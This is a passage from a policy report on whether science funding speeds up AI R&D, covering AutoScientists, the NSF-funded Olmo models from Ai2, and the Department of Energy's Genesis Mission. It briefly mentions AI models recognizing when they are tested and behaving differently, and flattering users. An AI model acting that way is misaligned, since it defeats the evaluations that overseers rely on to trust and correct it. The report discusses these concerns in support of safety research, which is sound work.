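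For the third test, AutoScientists improved Kermut, a program that predicts how mutations affect a protein. The agents used data from one experiment on how the coronavirus's spike protein binds to human cells. The researchers then froze the new program and applied it to 217 protein datasets, including the one the agents had used. The average rank correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.657 to 0.700, which is good evidence that the agents had found something general. But the average squared error got slightly worse, from 0.605 to 0.611. The agents had optimized the program to rank mutations correctly, and its predictions of the sizes of the effects did not improve.

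The same agents, organized the same way, therefore worked on drugs, proteins and language models. This is what one would expect if research skill carries over, but the test is less demanding than it appears because all three tasks consisted of writing and training machine-learning models on existing data. Much of what people call AI for science is now work of this kind, so it is already very close to AI R&D. The test does not show whether an agent good at planning experiments with living cells would also be good at training language models.

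*AutoScientists* acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation, a biomedical data program at the government health-research agency ARPA-H, the Gates Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Cancer Research UK and several drug companies, as well as Google and Amazon. Most of these funders presumably wanted better medicine, but the system they helped fund also finds improvements to language-model training twice as fast as a popular alternative. This fits the definition of a capabilities spillover better than anything AlphaFold or Kosmos has produced.

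The spillover was probably small. The language model was tiny by commercial standards, and an improvement found in five-minute runs may disappear in a model that trains for months. Karpathy's system was already free to use, and the leading AI companies have their own teams of agents. None of the funders can easily tell which part of the work its money supported.

### What correlated scores can show

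Newer language models tend to improve at many things at once, so their scores on science tests and AI R&D tests usually rise together. This correlation does not show that training a model on science will make it better at AI R&D.

The AutoScientists experiments allow a small comparison between scores on science tasks and scores on AI R&D. The researchers removed one feature of the system at a time and tested the four reduced versions on language-model training and three biomedical tasks. The complete system did best on all four tasks, but the ranking of the reduced versions varied by task. Their order on predicting how cells communicate matched their order on language-model training, apart from a tie for last place. On predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood plasma, the reduced version that was best at language-model training came last, while the order of the other three was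 consistent with their order on language-model training. With so few versions, some of this may be chance, but it suggests that a single science score is a poor guide to how well a system will do at AI R&D.

A simple model shows why even a strong correlation says little about a grant. Let a model's science score be g + u and its AI R&D score be g + v, where g is general ability, u is skill specific to science and v is skill specific to AI R&D. If these vary independently from model to model, the correlation between the scores is

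ρ = Var(g) / √[(Var(g) + Var(u)) · (Var(g) + Var(v))]

If the variance of general ability is four times that of either specific skill, ρ is 4/5, or 0.8. If a grant pays for training that raises only u, the science score goes up and the AI R&D score stays the same, even though the two are highly correlated across models. Periodic Neon is an example of a large u. It beat leading general models at reading X-ray patterns, but there is no reason to think it would beat them at designing a training run.

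A grant that raises g, by contrast, raises both scores. To find out which kind a grant is, researchers could train one copy of a model on extra science tasks and another on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare them on AI R&D tests. A correlation is useful for forecasting whatever its cause. A company whose new model leads on a broad range of science tests should expect it to be good at AI R&D too.

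### Why AI R&D is easier to automate than laboratory biology

Even if an agent were equally skilled at biology and AI R&D, it would speed up AI R&D more. Consider a project that consists of many rounds, in each of which someone decides what to try and then tests it. The number of rounds in a period of length T is

N = T / (t_think + t_test)

Suppose a person takes an hour to plan and program a change to a small language model, and the training run takes five minutes. An agent that plans and programs the change in two minutes shortens each round from 65 minutes to seven, so the project goes about nine times as fast. In a biology project where planning takes a day and growing and testing the cells takes two weeks, an agent that plans instantly shortens each round from 15 days to 14, so the project goes only about 7% faster.

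Fast tests also make doubtful results easier to check. When an improvement in language-model training was small enough to be luck, the AutoScientists agents repeated the run with a different random starting point, which took another five minutes. FutureHouse's Robin analyzed a cell experiment and got a much larger effect than a human analysis did. Repeating an experiment like that is harder because it takes fresh cells and a scientist's time, and the cells may behave differently the second time.

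Training adds to the difference because programming and machine learning offer AI companies thousands of automatically checkable tasks to train models on, while clinical trials do not. Models are therefore likely to become good at the checkable parts of AI R&D first, and then to apply that skill where tests are quickest. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) also expects the near-term effects to be clearest in machine learning and other fields where experiments run on computers, and expects progress on difficult physical experiments to take longer.

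Both biology and AI R&D include some tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically and others that can't. AutoScientists could improve a protein program quickly because laboratories had already made the measurements needed to score each new version. Public datasets make parts of biology automatically checkable in this way. In AI R&D, a change that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out can take weeks on thousands of chips. There is also no reliable automatic test of whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

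### Computing as a bottleneck

People who doubt that agents will greatly speed up AI R&D often point to limited computing power. If every idea needs a training run and a company's chips are already busy, thinking faster mostly adds to the ideas waiting to be tested.

The AutoScientists experiments allow a rough estimate of how strong this effect can be. On the language-model task, the time per experiment fell by a factor of 1.52 with two chips and 2.18 with four. By Amdahl's law, both figures imply that with a single chip, about 70% of the time was spent on training runs and about 30% on the agents' reasoning. Even if the agents could reason instantly, the work would go only 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. The training runs took five minutes each, and in a project where each run takes a week, faster reasoning would barely speed up the work.

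But an agent can also choose better experiments. AutoScientists reached the same result as Autoresearch with about half as many training runs, which is as good as having twice as many chips for that task. AlphaEvolve's improvements also let the same chips do more work. The bottleneck is much tighter for agents that only produce more ideas than for agents that produce better ones. It is still uncertain how far better judgment can replace experiments at the largest scale, and this is probably the main point of disagreement about how fast AI could improve itself.

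### What Google reports about its own progress

Google has used AlphaEvolve for longer than anyone else, so it is a good place to look for an overall effect. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

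A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. Here the term means that AI systems help people design, train and debug the next ones, not that the systems work alone.

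Both statements could be true. AI might be a major factor in progress even if progress is no faster than before, because it might otherwise have slowed as easy improvements ran out. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster over the year. Some of the change may also be real but too recent to appear in the October figures, which describe work done before then.

Both sources have interests that could bias them. The head of an AI laboratory has reason to impress customers and investors, while a company that reports a large speed-up may have to adopt stricter safeguards. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend. AlphaEvolve's published savings would also lead one to expect a steady trend, since a few days' worth of extra computing would not noticeably change a year of Google's progress. The October report is weaker evidence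 about the future, because the share of AI R&D that agents can do without help is still growing.

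## A science grant for a general language model: the National Science Foundation and Ai2

Better language-model training was probably a side effect for the funders of AutoScientists, but in August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) used science money to pay for language models directly. The NSF and the chip maker Nvidia awarded $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. The project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI).

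### The award and its purpose

NSF is contributing $75 million to the project and Nvidia $77 million. Nvidia's share comes as technology, resources and expertise, according to CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, so it may cost the company less than $77 million. The agreement runs until July 2030. NSF pays in stages and had committed $18.1 million by June 2026, according to a copy of the award record, NSF's *Research Infrastructure*. Noah Smith of Ai2 and the University of Washington leads the project, with partners at the universities of Washington, Hawaii at Hilo, New Hampshire and New Mexico.

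The models are meant to help scientists analyze research faster, write code, make charts and connect new results to old ones. NSF expects the first applications to include new materials, predictions of what proteins do, and fixes for "core weaknesses in today's large language models". The last of these is AI research. According to the award record, the best models are proprietary, so most AI scientists cannot study or improve them. In its announcement, Ai2 (2025) promised to advance "the science of AI itself" as well as science in general.

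NSF set out to fund a better open language model, so "spillover" is mostly the wrong word for that result. The word still fits what the leading AI companies gain by copying methods or hiring staff, because NSF wanted to help the researchers those companies shut out. For someone worried about faster AI, the distinction matters little except in deciding whom to argue with. NSF could not promise to avoid general capabilities without giving up much of the project.

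### What "fully open" means

Many companies release open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3. Anyone can download the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and run or adapt the model. But the companies usually keep the training data private. A fully open model also comes with the training data and everything else needed to recreate it.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 trained its main language models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training began with about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers and code. A second stage used 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, programming and question answering, and a third taught the models to handle long documents. The team then trained versions of the models on examples of step-by-step reasoning and on pairs of better and worse answers,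 and used reinforcement learning, partly on tasks that could be checked automatically. It released the data and code for each stage, as well as checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

One experiment shows why researchers want access to training data. Other groups had found that some models got much better at mathematics tests after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers at random. A likely explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions, and the extra training made them more likely to produce the memorized answers. Outsiders can't check this if the training data is private. Ettinger and colleagues removed test questions from Olmo 3's data and then trained the model with random rewards. Its scores stayed flat or fell, which is good evidence that its gains from real rewards did not come only from memorized answers.

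Checkpoints also let a safety researcher test whether certain documents teach a model to flatter its users. The researcher can continue training from a checkpoint with and without those documents and compare the results. In November 2026 Ai2 released five small models for such experiments, with 1,707 checkpoints. The smallest model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight chips, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, so a university can afford to repeat the whole run.

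Outside researchers use these releases. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) compares several Olmo models with older open ones to study how language ability develops during training. Ai2 also points to independent work that found unintended behaviors and gaps in medical knowledge in its models, and traced the origins of some of their reasoning. A company could do the same research on its own models, but it would decide which results to publish.

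### What the award has paid for

Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the project's website, lists eight models and methods, including Olmo 3, the video model Molmo 2, the coding agents SERA, and the research agent DR Tulu. The list probably overstates what the award caused. Olmo 3 was released on November 20, 2025, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, three months after the award, and the new computing cluster did not begin operating until May 2026. BAR, a training method on the list, is dated July 2025, before the award was announced, though that date may be an error.

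When the cluster opened, Ai2 gave a shorter list of results in *Open by design* (2026). Molmo 2 can follow objects through a video, and MolmoPoint is better at pointing to things in an image. Olmo Hybrid is a language model that learns from less data, and a fourth project trains search agents to learn from their earlier attempts. None of the four is a tool for a particular science. At that stage, Ai2 was still approaching scientists to make sure its next models would be useful to them.

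Ai2's job advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* describes plans for CellOLMo, which will combine a model such as Olmo with data on individual brain cells from people with Alzheimer's disease. The researchers want to know whether a model also trained on text about biology does better than one trained only on molecular data. If it doesn't, that would weaken the case for funding general models to help biology.

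Olmo 3.1 Think, a version of Olmo 3 that received three more weeks of reinforcement learning, shows how general the product is. The table uses scores from Ettinger and colleagues to compare it with its predecessor and a Qwen model of the same size.

| Test | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
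| Following exact instructions (IFBench) | 36.4 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Olmo 3 beats Qwen 3 at contest mathematics but scores ten points lower on science questions. Science still contributed to its general abilities. Because academic papers are long, the team used millions of them to train the model to work with long documents of any kind. The team then published the collection, the largest of its type that anyone can download.

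### What a leading company could learn

Olmo 3's weights are of little use to a company at the frontier. The model competed with open models of its own size, and by late 2026 the leading companies had replaced their models several times. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. According to NetEase, GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 100,000 newer chips.

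The methods could matter more, and Ai2 wants other laboratories to save money by using them. It estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. If that were true of Olmo 3, the experiments would have cost about $12.5 million in addition to the $2.75 million for the final model, and their lessons are now free. $12.5 million is a lot of money for a university or a small start-up, but not for a company that spends billions on computing.

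Some of the lessons are failures, which companies seldom publish. In one stage of training, the model sees two answers to the same question and learns to prefer the better one. Ettinger and colleagues tried to improve this stage by having stronger models write the answers, but the average score was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old data. They think both answers had become too good, leaving little difference to learn from. Deliberately making the rejected answer worse raised the average to 57.4. Adding pairs in which a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one raised it to 60.4, and other developers can start from that version without repeating the earlier experiments.

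Olmo Hybrid is the result with the largest possible effect. In a standard language model, attention gets expensive in long texts. A hybrid replaces many of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size. Ai2 reports that Olmo Hybrid matches earlier models with about half the training data in some cases. Suppose a frontier company got the same saving, each token cost as much to process as before, and the company was quadrupling its training computing every year. The saving would then be worth

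ln(2) / ln(4) = 0.5 years

of normal growth, while the 1% cut in Gemini's training time was worth less than three days.

The true figure is almost certainly far smaller. Ai2 tested the design on a model with 7 billion parameters, so the saving may not carry over to a much larger one. Hybrid designs were also already public. When Ai2 compared Olmicro, which has a similar design, with other small models, the earlier hybrid Falcon-H1 scored higher on a similar computing budget. A company that already uses such a design gains nothing from reading about Ai2's. Ettinger and colleagues also report a fourfold speed-up in reinforcement learning, but they measured it against Ai2's own earlier system, so Ai2 may largely have been catching up with other developers.

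Companies say little about how they train their models, so it is hard to find out what they have copied from Ai2. Ai2 has certainly taken a good deal from them. Its post-training data includes answers written by other developers' models, and its program for splitting text into tokens derives from one of OpenAI's.

Openness therefore seems to help people outside the leading companies much more than those inside, who have their own data, checkpoints and failed experiments. The outsiders include both safety researchers at universities and smaller developers who want to catch up, and the same release helps both groups. A trend line through the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models predicts the score of the largest to within 0.3 points, which makes the models useful for studying how abilities emerge and for choosing a better training recipe with less compute. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*,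 from December 2026, focuses more on capabilities. It announces a research agent with 4 billion parameters, along with a program that anyone can use to generate search tasks and simulated environments for training such agents on any subject.

Safety research on small models can show how training data produces a habit, but some of the most worrying behavior, such as recognizing a test and acting differently, may appear reliably only in more capable models. An open model is most useful for alignment research if it is capable enough to have the problems researchers want to study, but such a model costs more to build, and competitors can learn more from it. On present evidence, Ai2's models are far enough behind the frontier that they seem to help outside researchers more than they help leading companies.

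### The move to Microsoft

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned in March 2026. GeekWire reported that Microsoft hired him and three colleagues later that month for its Superintelligence team. The colleagues included Hanna Hajishirzi, who helped lead both the Olmo models and the NSF project, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo. By mid-May, according to GeekWire, at least ten former Ai2 employees had joined Microsoft, which said they were working on the team's core mission and on post-training. Six of the ten are among the 30 core contributors listed in the Olmo 3 report.

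These moves probably helped a frontier developer more than the open releases did. Microsoft could already download Olmo 3's weights, data and code for free, and it still wanted the people. People who have trained models evidently know a lot that a technical report leaves out, such as which warning signs to ignore when a run goes wrong.

The NSF award doesn't seem to have caused the departures. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". People familiar with the matter also blamed a change at Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. The foundation was replacing Ai2's annual budget with funding for individual proposals, and these people expected it to favor practical uses of AI over open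 general models. The foundation says Ai2's work and mission remain the same.

If that account is right, moving money from general models to applications appears to have helped send experienced model builders to Microsoft, which is trying to build superintelligence. This is awkward for funders who hope to avoid speeding up AI, because they would normally make the same move. The model builders might have left anyway, since Microsoft could offer far more computing power than any charity. But a funder that closes a program also has to consider where the program's staff will go.

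The project continues under Smith, who stayed. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned to lead its research. Hilf said that the departures did not affect the NSF and Nvidia commitment and that Ai2's programs for 2026 were fully funded. The award probably added little to Olmo at first, because Ai2 had other money for it. It could add much more from 2027 if Allen's foundation turns away from general models, since NSF and Nvidia would then be paying for work that might otherwise stop.

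## The Genesis Mission and the US national laboratories

The US Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which funds nearly 300 projects, from fusion reactors to plant genetics, whereas NSF funded one nonprofit for one family of models. Genesis relies heavily on the department's 17 national laboratories, with their supercomputers, particle accelerators and decades of data. Most of what it has funded so far is more ordinary than its founding documents suggest. They mention self-improving AI, better chips and agents that automate research, which makes Genesis sound like the public program most likely to speed up AI R&D.

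### From a budget law to a national program

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (Public Law 119-21), a large tax and spending law. Section 50404 (full text in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, 2025) gave the Secretary of Energy $150 million to spend by the end of September 2026. The national laboratories were to work with American industry to clean and structure the department's scientific data so that AI models could learn from it. The secretary also had to begin work on "self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering" that use this data, and had to share the models with scientists through an "American science cloud".

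The same section allows the data to be used to develop microelectronics that are more capable and use less energy. Because Congress named chip development as a purpose, better AI chips would be an intended result of this money and not a capabilities spillover.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, with the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) quotes the order's plan for a platform that uses federal datasets to train scientific models and create agents that "test new hypotheses" and "automate research workflows". The order provided no money. The Biden administration had proposed a similar program, FASST, but it never got beyond planning.

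The Department of Energy then chose 26 challenges for the mission. Its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* includes commercial fusion, water forecasts, quantum computing, nuclear cleanup and several tasks for the nuclear weapons program. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, finds that most of the challenges grew out of the laboratories' existing projects. It recommends choosing fewer, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal.

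In March 2026 the department invited proposals for $293 million in grants. Small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 to spend nine months testing whether AI gives them a measurable advantage in one research task. Larger teams could apply for $6 million to $15 million over three years. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, who runs Genesis, told Axios that the call drew about two and a half times as many applications as the department's next largest.

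In July the Department of Energy selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). In October it added 12 larger projects and six small ones, bringing its count for the first year to 297.

The Department of Energy's October announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier announcements used "AI". The projects are more modest than that term suggests. One will build a computer replica of a fusion device, and another will design enzymes. A team at the University of California San Diego will make the database of known RNA structures five times larger, which may ease the data shortage that has held back RNA structure prediction.

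### How much of the money is new

The announced sums overlap, cover different periods and come from different budgets, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Announcement | Amount | Period | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 50404, July 2025 | $150 million | To September 2026 | New money from Congress |
| First awards, December 2025 | Over $320 million | Not stated | Partly section 50404, partly other department funds |
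| Call for proposals, March 2026 | $293 million | Nine months to three years | Mostly the department's regular budget |
| Commitments, July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Several years | Several federal agencies |
| Larger projects, October 2026 | $159 million | Three years | The department's Office of Science |
| Budget request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | One-time | Money that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects |

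The money that is most clearly new is the $150 million in section 50404, plus $115 million that the same law gave the department's nuclear weapons agency for AI. Some of this money went into the December awards. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025), those awards paid for the science cloud, a consortium for AI models, 14 robotics projects and 37 projects on data and models. Zhang points out that the department had opened the competition for some of the awards in 2024, a year before Genesis existed. IFP reports that most of the money for the December awards and the March call comes from the department's regular appropriations or from the laboratories' own research funds.

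Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, mentions the $5 billion together with the 278 projects, but those projects get only a small part of it. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) says that the largest project, $60 million over three years for nuclear energy, accounts for about a fifth of their funding, so the total is roughly $300 million. The other 277 projects would then average less than $900,000 each, so most of them must be nine-month tests.

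AIP also lists what some agencies promised. The Energy Department put over $250 million into research awards, the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027, and NASA estimated over $100 million across several years. These add up to about $1.85 billion, which leaves more than $3 billion of the headline figure without a breakdown. The largest item, the Defense Department's 2027 funding, was still a plan because Congress had not yet passed that year's budget.

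Annual figures are much smaller. The October awards come to about $53 million a year, and the big nuclear project to $20 million a year. The president did not request money for Genesis by name for 2027. The administration instead wanted to spend $1.2 billion in old hydrogen funding on supercomputers and quantum computing (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). By mid-2026, the House had signaled that it would not agree, and the Senate was undecided.

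### Did Genesis take money from other science?

Genesis draws on the department's regular budget, so it has to compete with other programs for money. Cho reported in *Science* that when Genesis began, some researchers feared that the Office of Science, the department's main funder of physics and chemistry, would become an office of "misfit research". The Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents research organizations, complained in December 2025 that core research funding had fallen 8.4% in two years. It was willing to support up to $5 billion in extra funding for Genesis, fusion, quantum research and microelectronics, but only after Congress had covered the Office of Science's basic needs.

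In November 2026, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). He had already argued that Congress controls the budget and should give science more money. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he asks for higher research spending and a law making Genesis permanent.

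The budget figures partly support Gil. Congress gave the Office of Science $8.24 billion for 2025 and $8.25 billion for 2026, although the president had asked for a 14% cut. The most specific version of the charge is also doubtful. Griffin (2026), in *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, claims that the department moved nearly 10% of the office's budget into new Genesis grants. That would be more than $800 million, but the March call was for $293 million, or about 3.5% of the budget.

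Even before Gil's November interview, critics were complaining more broadly about the administration's cuts to science. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, said in December 2025 that it had terminated billions of dollars in grants and fired world-class scientists. For 2027, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, including more than half of its biological and environmental research (Department of Energy, *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*), and cutting NSF by 55%. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, welcomed the Genesis grants but worried about these cuts.

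A flat total also leaves the question open, because a new $293 million call must then either replace other grants or rename work that would have gone ahead anyway. The published figures can't show which happened, since a Genesis chemistry grant and an ordinary chemistry grant can come out of the same budget line. The charge of diversion is fair if Genesis replaced other grants. If it mostly renamed existing work, Gil is right, but Genesis has added much less research than the announcements suggest.

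The effect on AI also differs, because renaming a project adds nothing to AI R&D, while replacing ordinary grants with AI grants moves more scientists into work with AI.

### The science cloud and the new supercomputers

The American Science Cloud mainly gives researchers shared access to the department's existing supercomputers, instruments and datasets. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee leads it, and the department gave it $40 million in December 2025. With one login, a researcher can find a dataset in a catalog, run a simulation on one laboratory's computer and pass the results to an AI model. CDO Magazine reports that a gateway also gives users access to commercial frontier models.

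Three new machines are meant to provide more computing for AI. Oak Ridge is working with AMD on Lux, and Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is working with Oracle and Nvidia on Equinox and Solstice. The laboratories planned to start using Lux and Equinox in 2026. Nvidia says Solstice will have 100,000 of its Blackwell chips. That number is close to the one reported for GPT-6 Astra, so a laboratory could in principle train a very large language model on Solstice.

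Many research groups will share these machines and will probably use much of the computing time for simulations and specialized models. Solstice might even slow commercial AI very slightly by taking up scarce chips, unless the companies that help build it keep part of the machine for their own use.

The laboratories can already run language models on a large scale. In one demonstration, researchers ran Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on 2,048 nodes of Argonne's Aurora supercomputer. They processed 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes, or about 670,000 a second. This capacity lets thousands of agents work at the same time without making any of them more intelligent.

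### What "self-improving" means in practice

The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, builds tools that other Genesis projects share. Argonne leads it with a $30 million award. One group prepares data, another collects good research practices, and a third negotiates agreements with companies. A fourth, called BASE, develops AI tools and has six teams.

The Department of Energy's slides from March 2026 list "AI Self Improvement" as the work of one of these teams. ModCon (2026) describes the team's goal as keeping specialized scientific models up to date, which is different from the recursive self-improvement that AI companies talk about, despite the similar name. The team's software, APEIRON, monitors a model while it works, detects when its predictions start to go wrong, and starts further training on new data.

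As an example, take a model that predicts the intensity of each pulse from a particle accelerator.

1. The model makes a prediction ŷ for each pulse, and an instrument measures the true value y.
2. The software averages the errors over the last n pulses and compares the result with a limit h that the scientists chose. A simple test for drift is (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| > h.
3. Suppose the average error is normally 2% and the limit is 5%. A magnet slowly warms up, the beam behaves differently, and the error rises to 6%.
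4. The software trains the model on recent measurements and checks whether the error falls again.

The model improves only by adjusting to a changing machine. It does not invent training methods or design its successor. In April 2026, scientists could connect their own models to APEIRON, but the team was still working on using it at scale.

Some of this could in principle help AI R&D. Language models also go out of date, and they can lose some of what they knew when they learn new material. A good general solution would be valuable to every AI company. But methods that work for a small model with a clear error measure may not work for a language model with a trillion parameters. There is also little sign that outsiders are using the code. APEIRON has three stars, which users give to projects they like, on a copy of ModCon's GitHub page, *The Transformational AI Models Consortium*.

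The team's work is a modest version of what Congress asked for in Section 50404, which required only "seed efforts" and is mostly about data. But a later team could read the section as permission to build something closer to self-improving AI, and nothing in it would prevent this.

### What the safety team does

Another BASE team, working on "Safety and Security", is building agents that examine the scientific models of other Genesis teams.

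A fingerprinting agent first reads the model's code, design, weights and sample outputs, and writes a structured file describing the model. Another agent estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are. A red-team agent looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them, while a blue-team agent tries to defend against the attacks. An explainability agent helps the scientists understand how the model gets from inputs to outputs. The scientists then receive a report with suggested changes. They can run these checks on a laptop, or automatically whenever someone changes the code.

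This work is useful, especially for a model that controls a power grid or a reactor, but it is mostly about reliability and security and has little to do with whether a capable general AI pursues its users' aims. The red-team agents are the part most likely to help alignment research, since developers of general models also need automated ways to find bad behavior.

The department's award notice gives one sum for the whole consortium and no team budgets. An equal split of the $30 million among ModCon's three supporting groups and the six BASE teams would give each about $3.3 million. ModCon's slides name eight people on the safety team and nine on the self-improvement team, so the two efforts appear similar in size, though some members may work part-time.

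The laboratories seem to want both. ModCon asked its research teams for their most important needs, and a small number have replied. Seven named surrogates, which are fast AI models that imitate slow simulations. Five named help with programming, and another five named adversarial evaluation, which is close to what the red-team agent does. Only two named hypothesis generation.

### Sorting the projects

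Sorting the Genesis projects by what they are meant to produce can show how much of the program could help AI R&D. ModCon's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026) lists 16 early research teams. A Department of Energy list of $87 million in awards has 31 entries but 28 projects, because four laboratories share one project. Three projects are on both lists, which leaves 41. The March call for proposals adds 21 topics, which give an idea of what the hundreds of later projects are about.

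Under the rule, a project counts as direct if its main product is AI for programming, for scientific reasoning in general, or for coordinating research agents across fields. A project that fails this test counts as indirect if it aims at better chips, data centers or energy supply. Any other project is classed as having no plausible use in AI R&D.

| Use in AI R&D | Early projects | Topics in the March call |
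|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 2 |
| Indirect | 11 | 6 |
| None plausible | 28 | 13 |
| Total | 41 | 21 |

The direct projects are an Argonne-led team that uses AI to adapt scientific programs to new supercomputers, and an Oak Ridge test site for groups of research agents. The two direct topics, programming for supercomputers and "AI for Scientific Reasoning", are similar to these projects. Making code run well on a new chip is also a large part of AI R&D, as Google's use of AlphaEvolve shows. But the AI companies already have strong coding agents and strong incentives to improve them without a federal grant.

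Three of the 11 indirect projects concern chips. One of these, AXESS, designs chips for space, high radiation and extreme cold rather than for data center conditions. The other eight concern electricity, and six of those are about fusion, which is unlikely to power many data centers within a few years. Work on the grid and ordinary nuclear power could matter sooner. The department's microelectronics challenge mentions efficient semiconductors for AI, and another of its challenges is about American leadership in data centers. Gains of this kind are therefore intended, as are those from the chip clause in section 50404.

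The 28 remaining projects, which include models of photosynthesis, data from particle colliders, and robots that grow microbes, resemble AlphaFold more than Kosmos.

The largest uncertainty in the count is how to classify six projects that build agents for a single field, namely catalysts, enzymes, plant experiments, particle accelerators, fusion or the power grid. If all six counted as direct, the totals would be eight direct, nine indirect and 24 with no plausible use. The stricter count, which does not treat them as direct, is probably better because the agents' general ability comes largely from a commercial language model, and the public money pays for connecting it to an accelerator or a chemistry database.

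The numbers also exclude ModCon itself, whose shared framework for agents would count as direct and is available to every project. Its designers want it to coordinate thousands of language models and agents. An AI company could find this useful, but only if it preferred the framework to its own software. The department has also invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative. If that initiative pays for general language models, as NSF did at Ai2, it would affect AI R&D more directly than any of the 41 projects.

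### Agreements with AI companies

In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. These state an intention to work together and usually don't commit anyone to a particular project. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, as well as chip makers, cloud companies and Periodic Labs. By April 2026 there were 26 partners, and in July the consortium opened to universities.

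According to IFP, members contribute computing power, AI tokens, expertise or other support in return for access to the department's data, expertise and facilities. At the July summit, Gil announced over $800 million in contributions. Google promised $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, about 5% of the total.

Such sums are hard to interpret because the companies set the prices. A credit that a customer would buy for $100 may cost Google far less to provide, and some of the scientists who try its models for free will later pay for them. The contributions could still save public money if the laboratories would otherwise have bought the same services.

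Genesis relies on these companies for its most general technology. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* says its agents run on the best reasoning models from American industry. The department also publishes "Genesis Skills", which its *Transformational AI and Data* describes as instructions that teach Anthropic's Claude Code to use scientific tools and data. The skills follow an open standard, so other agents can use them too. Like access to AlphaFold, they make commercial agents better at science but probably not at AI R&D.

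The movement of people may matter more over time. Gil wants Genesis to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI in research. Most of them will learn to use models rather than build them, and those skills are less scarce in AI companies than the ones Ai2's staff took to Microsoft.

### How Co-Scientist works

The systems Google has offered to the national laboratories include Co-Scientist, a general research agent it introduced in 2025. Co-Scientist is a team of agents, all running on Gemini models, that proposes hypotheses for people to test.

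1. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language, for example finding an existing drug that might slow a certain cancer.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses.
3. A reflection agent reviews them like a critical colleague, checking whether each one is plausible, new and testable.
4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes after a simulated debate, and picks a winner each time.
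5. An evolution agent combines and improves the best ones, which then enter the tournament again. Another agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and passes them on, so that the next round can avoid the same mistakes.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

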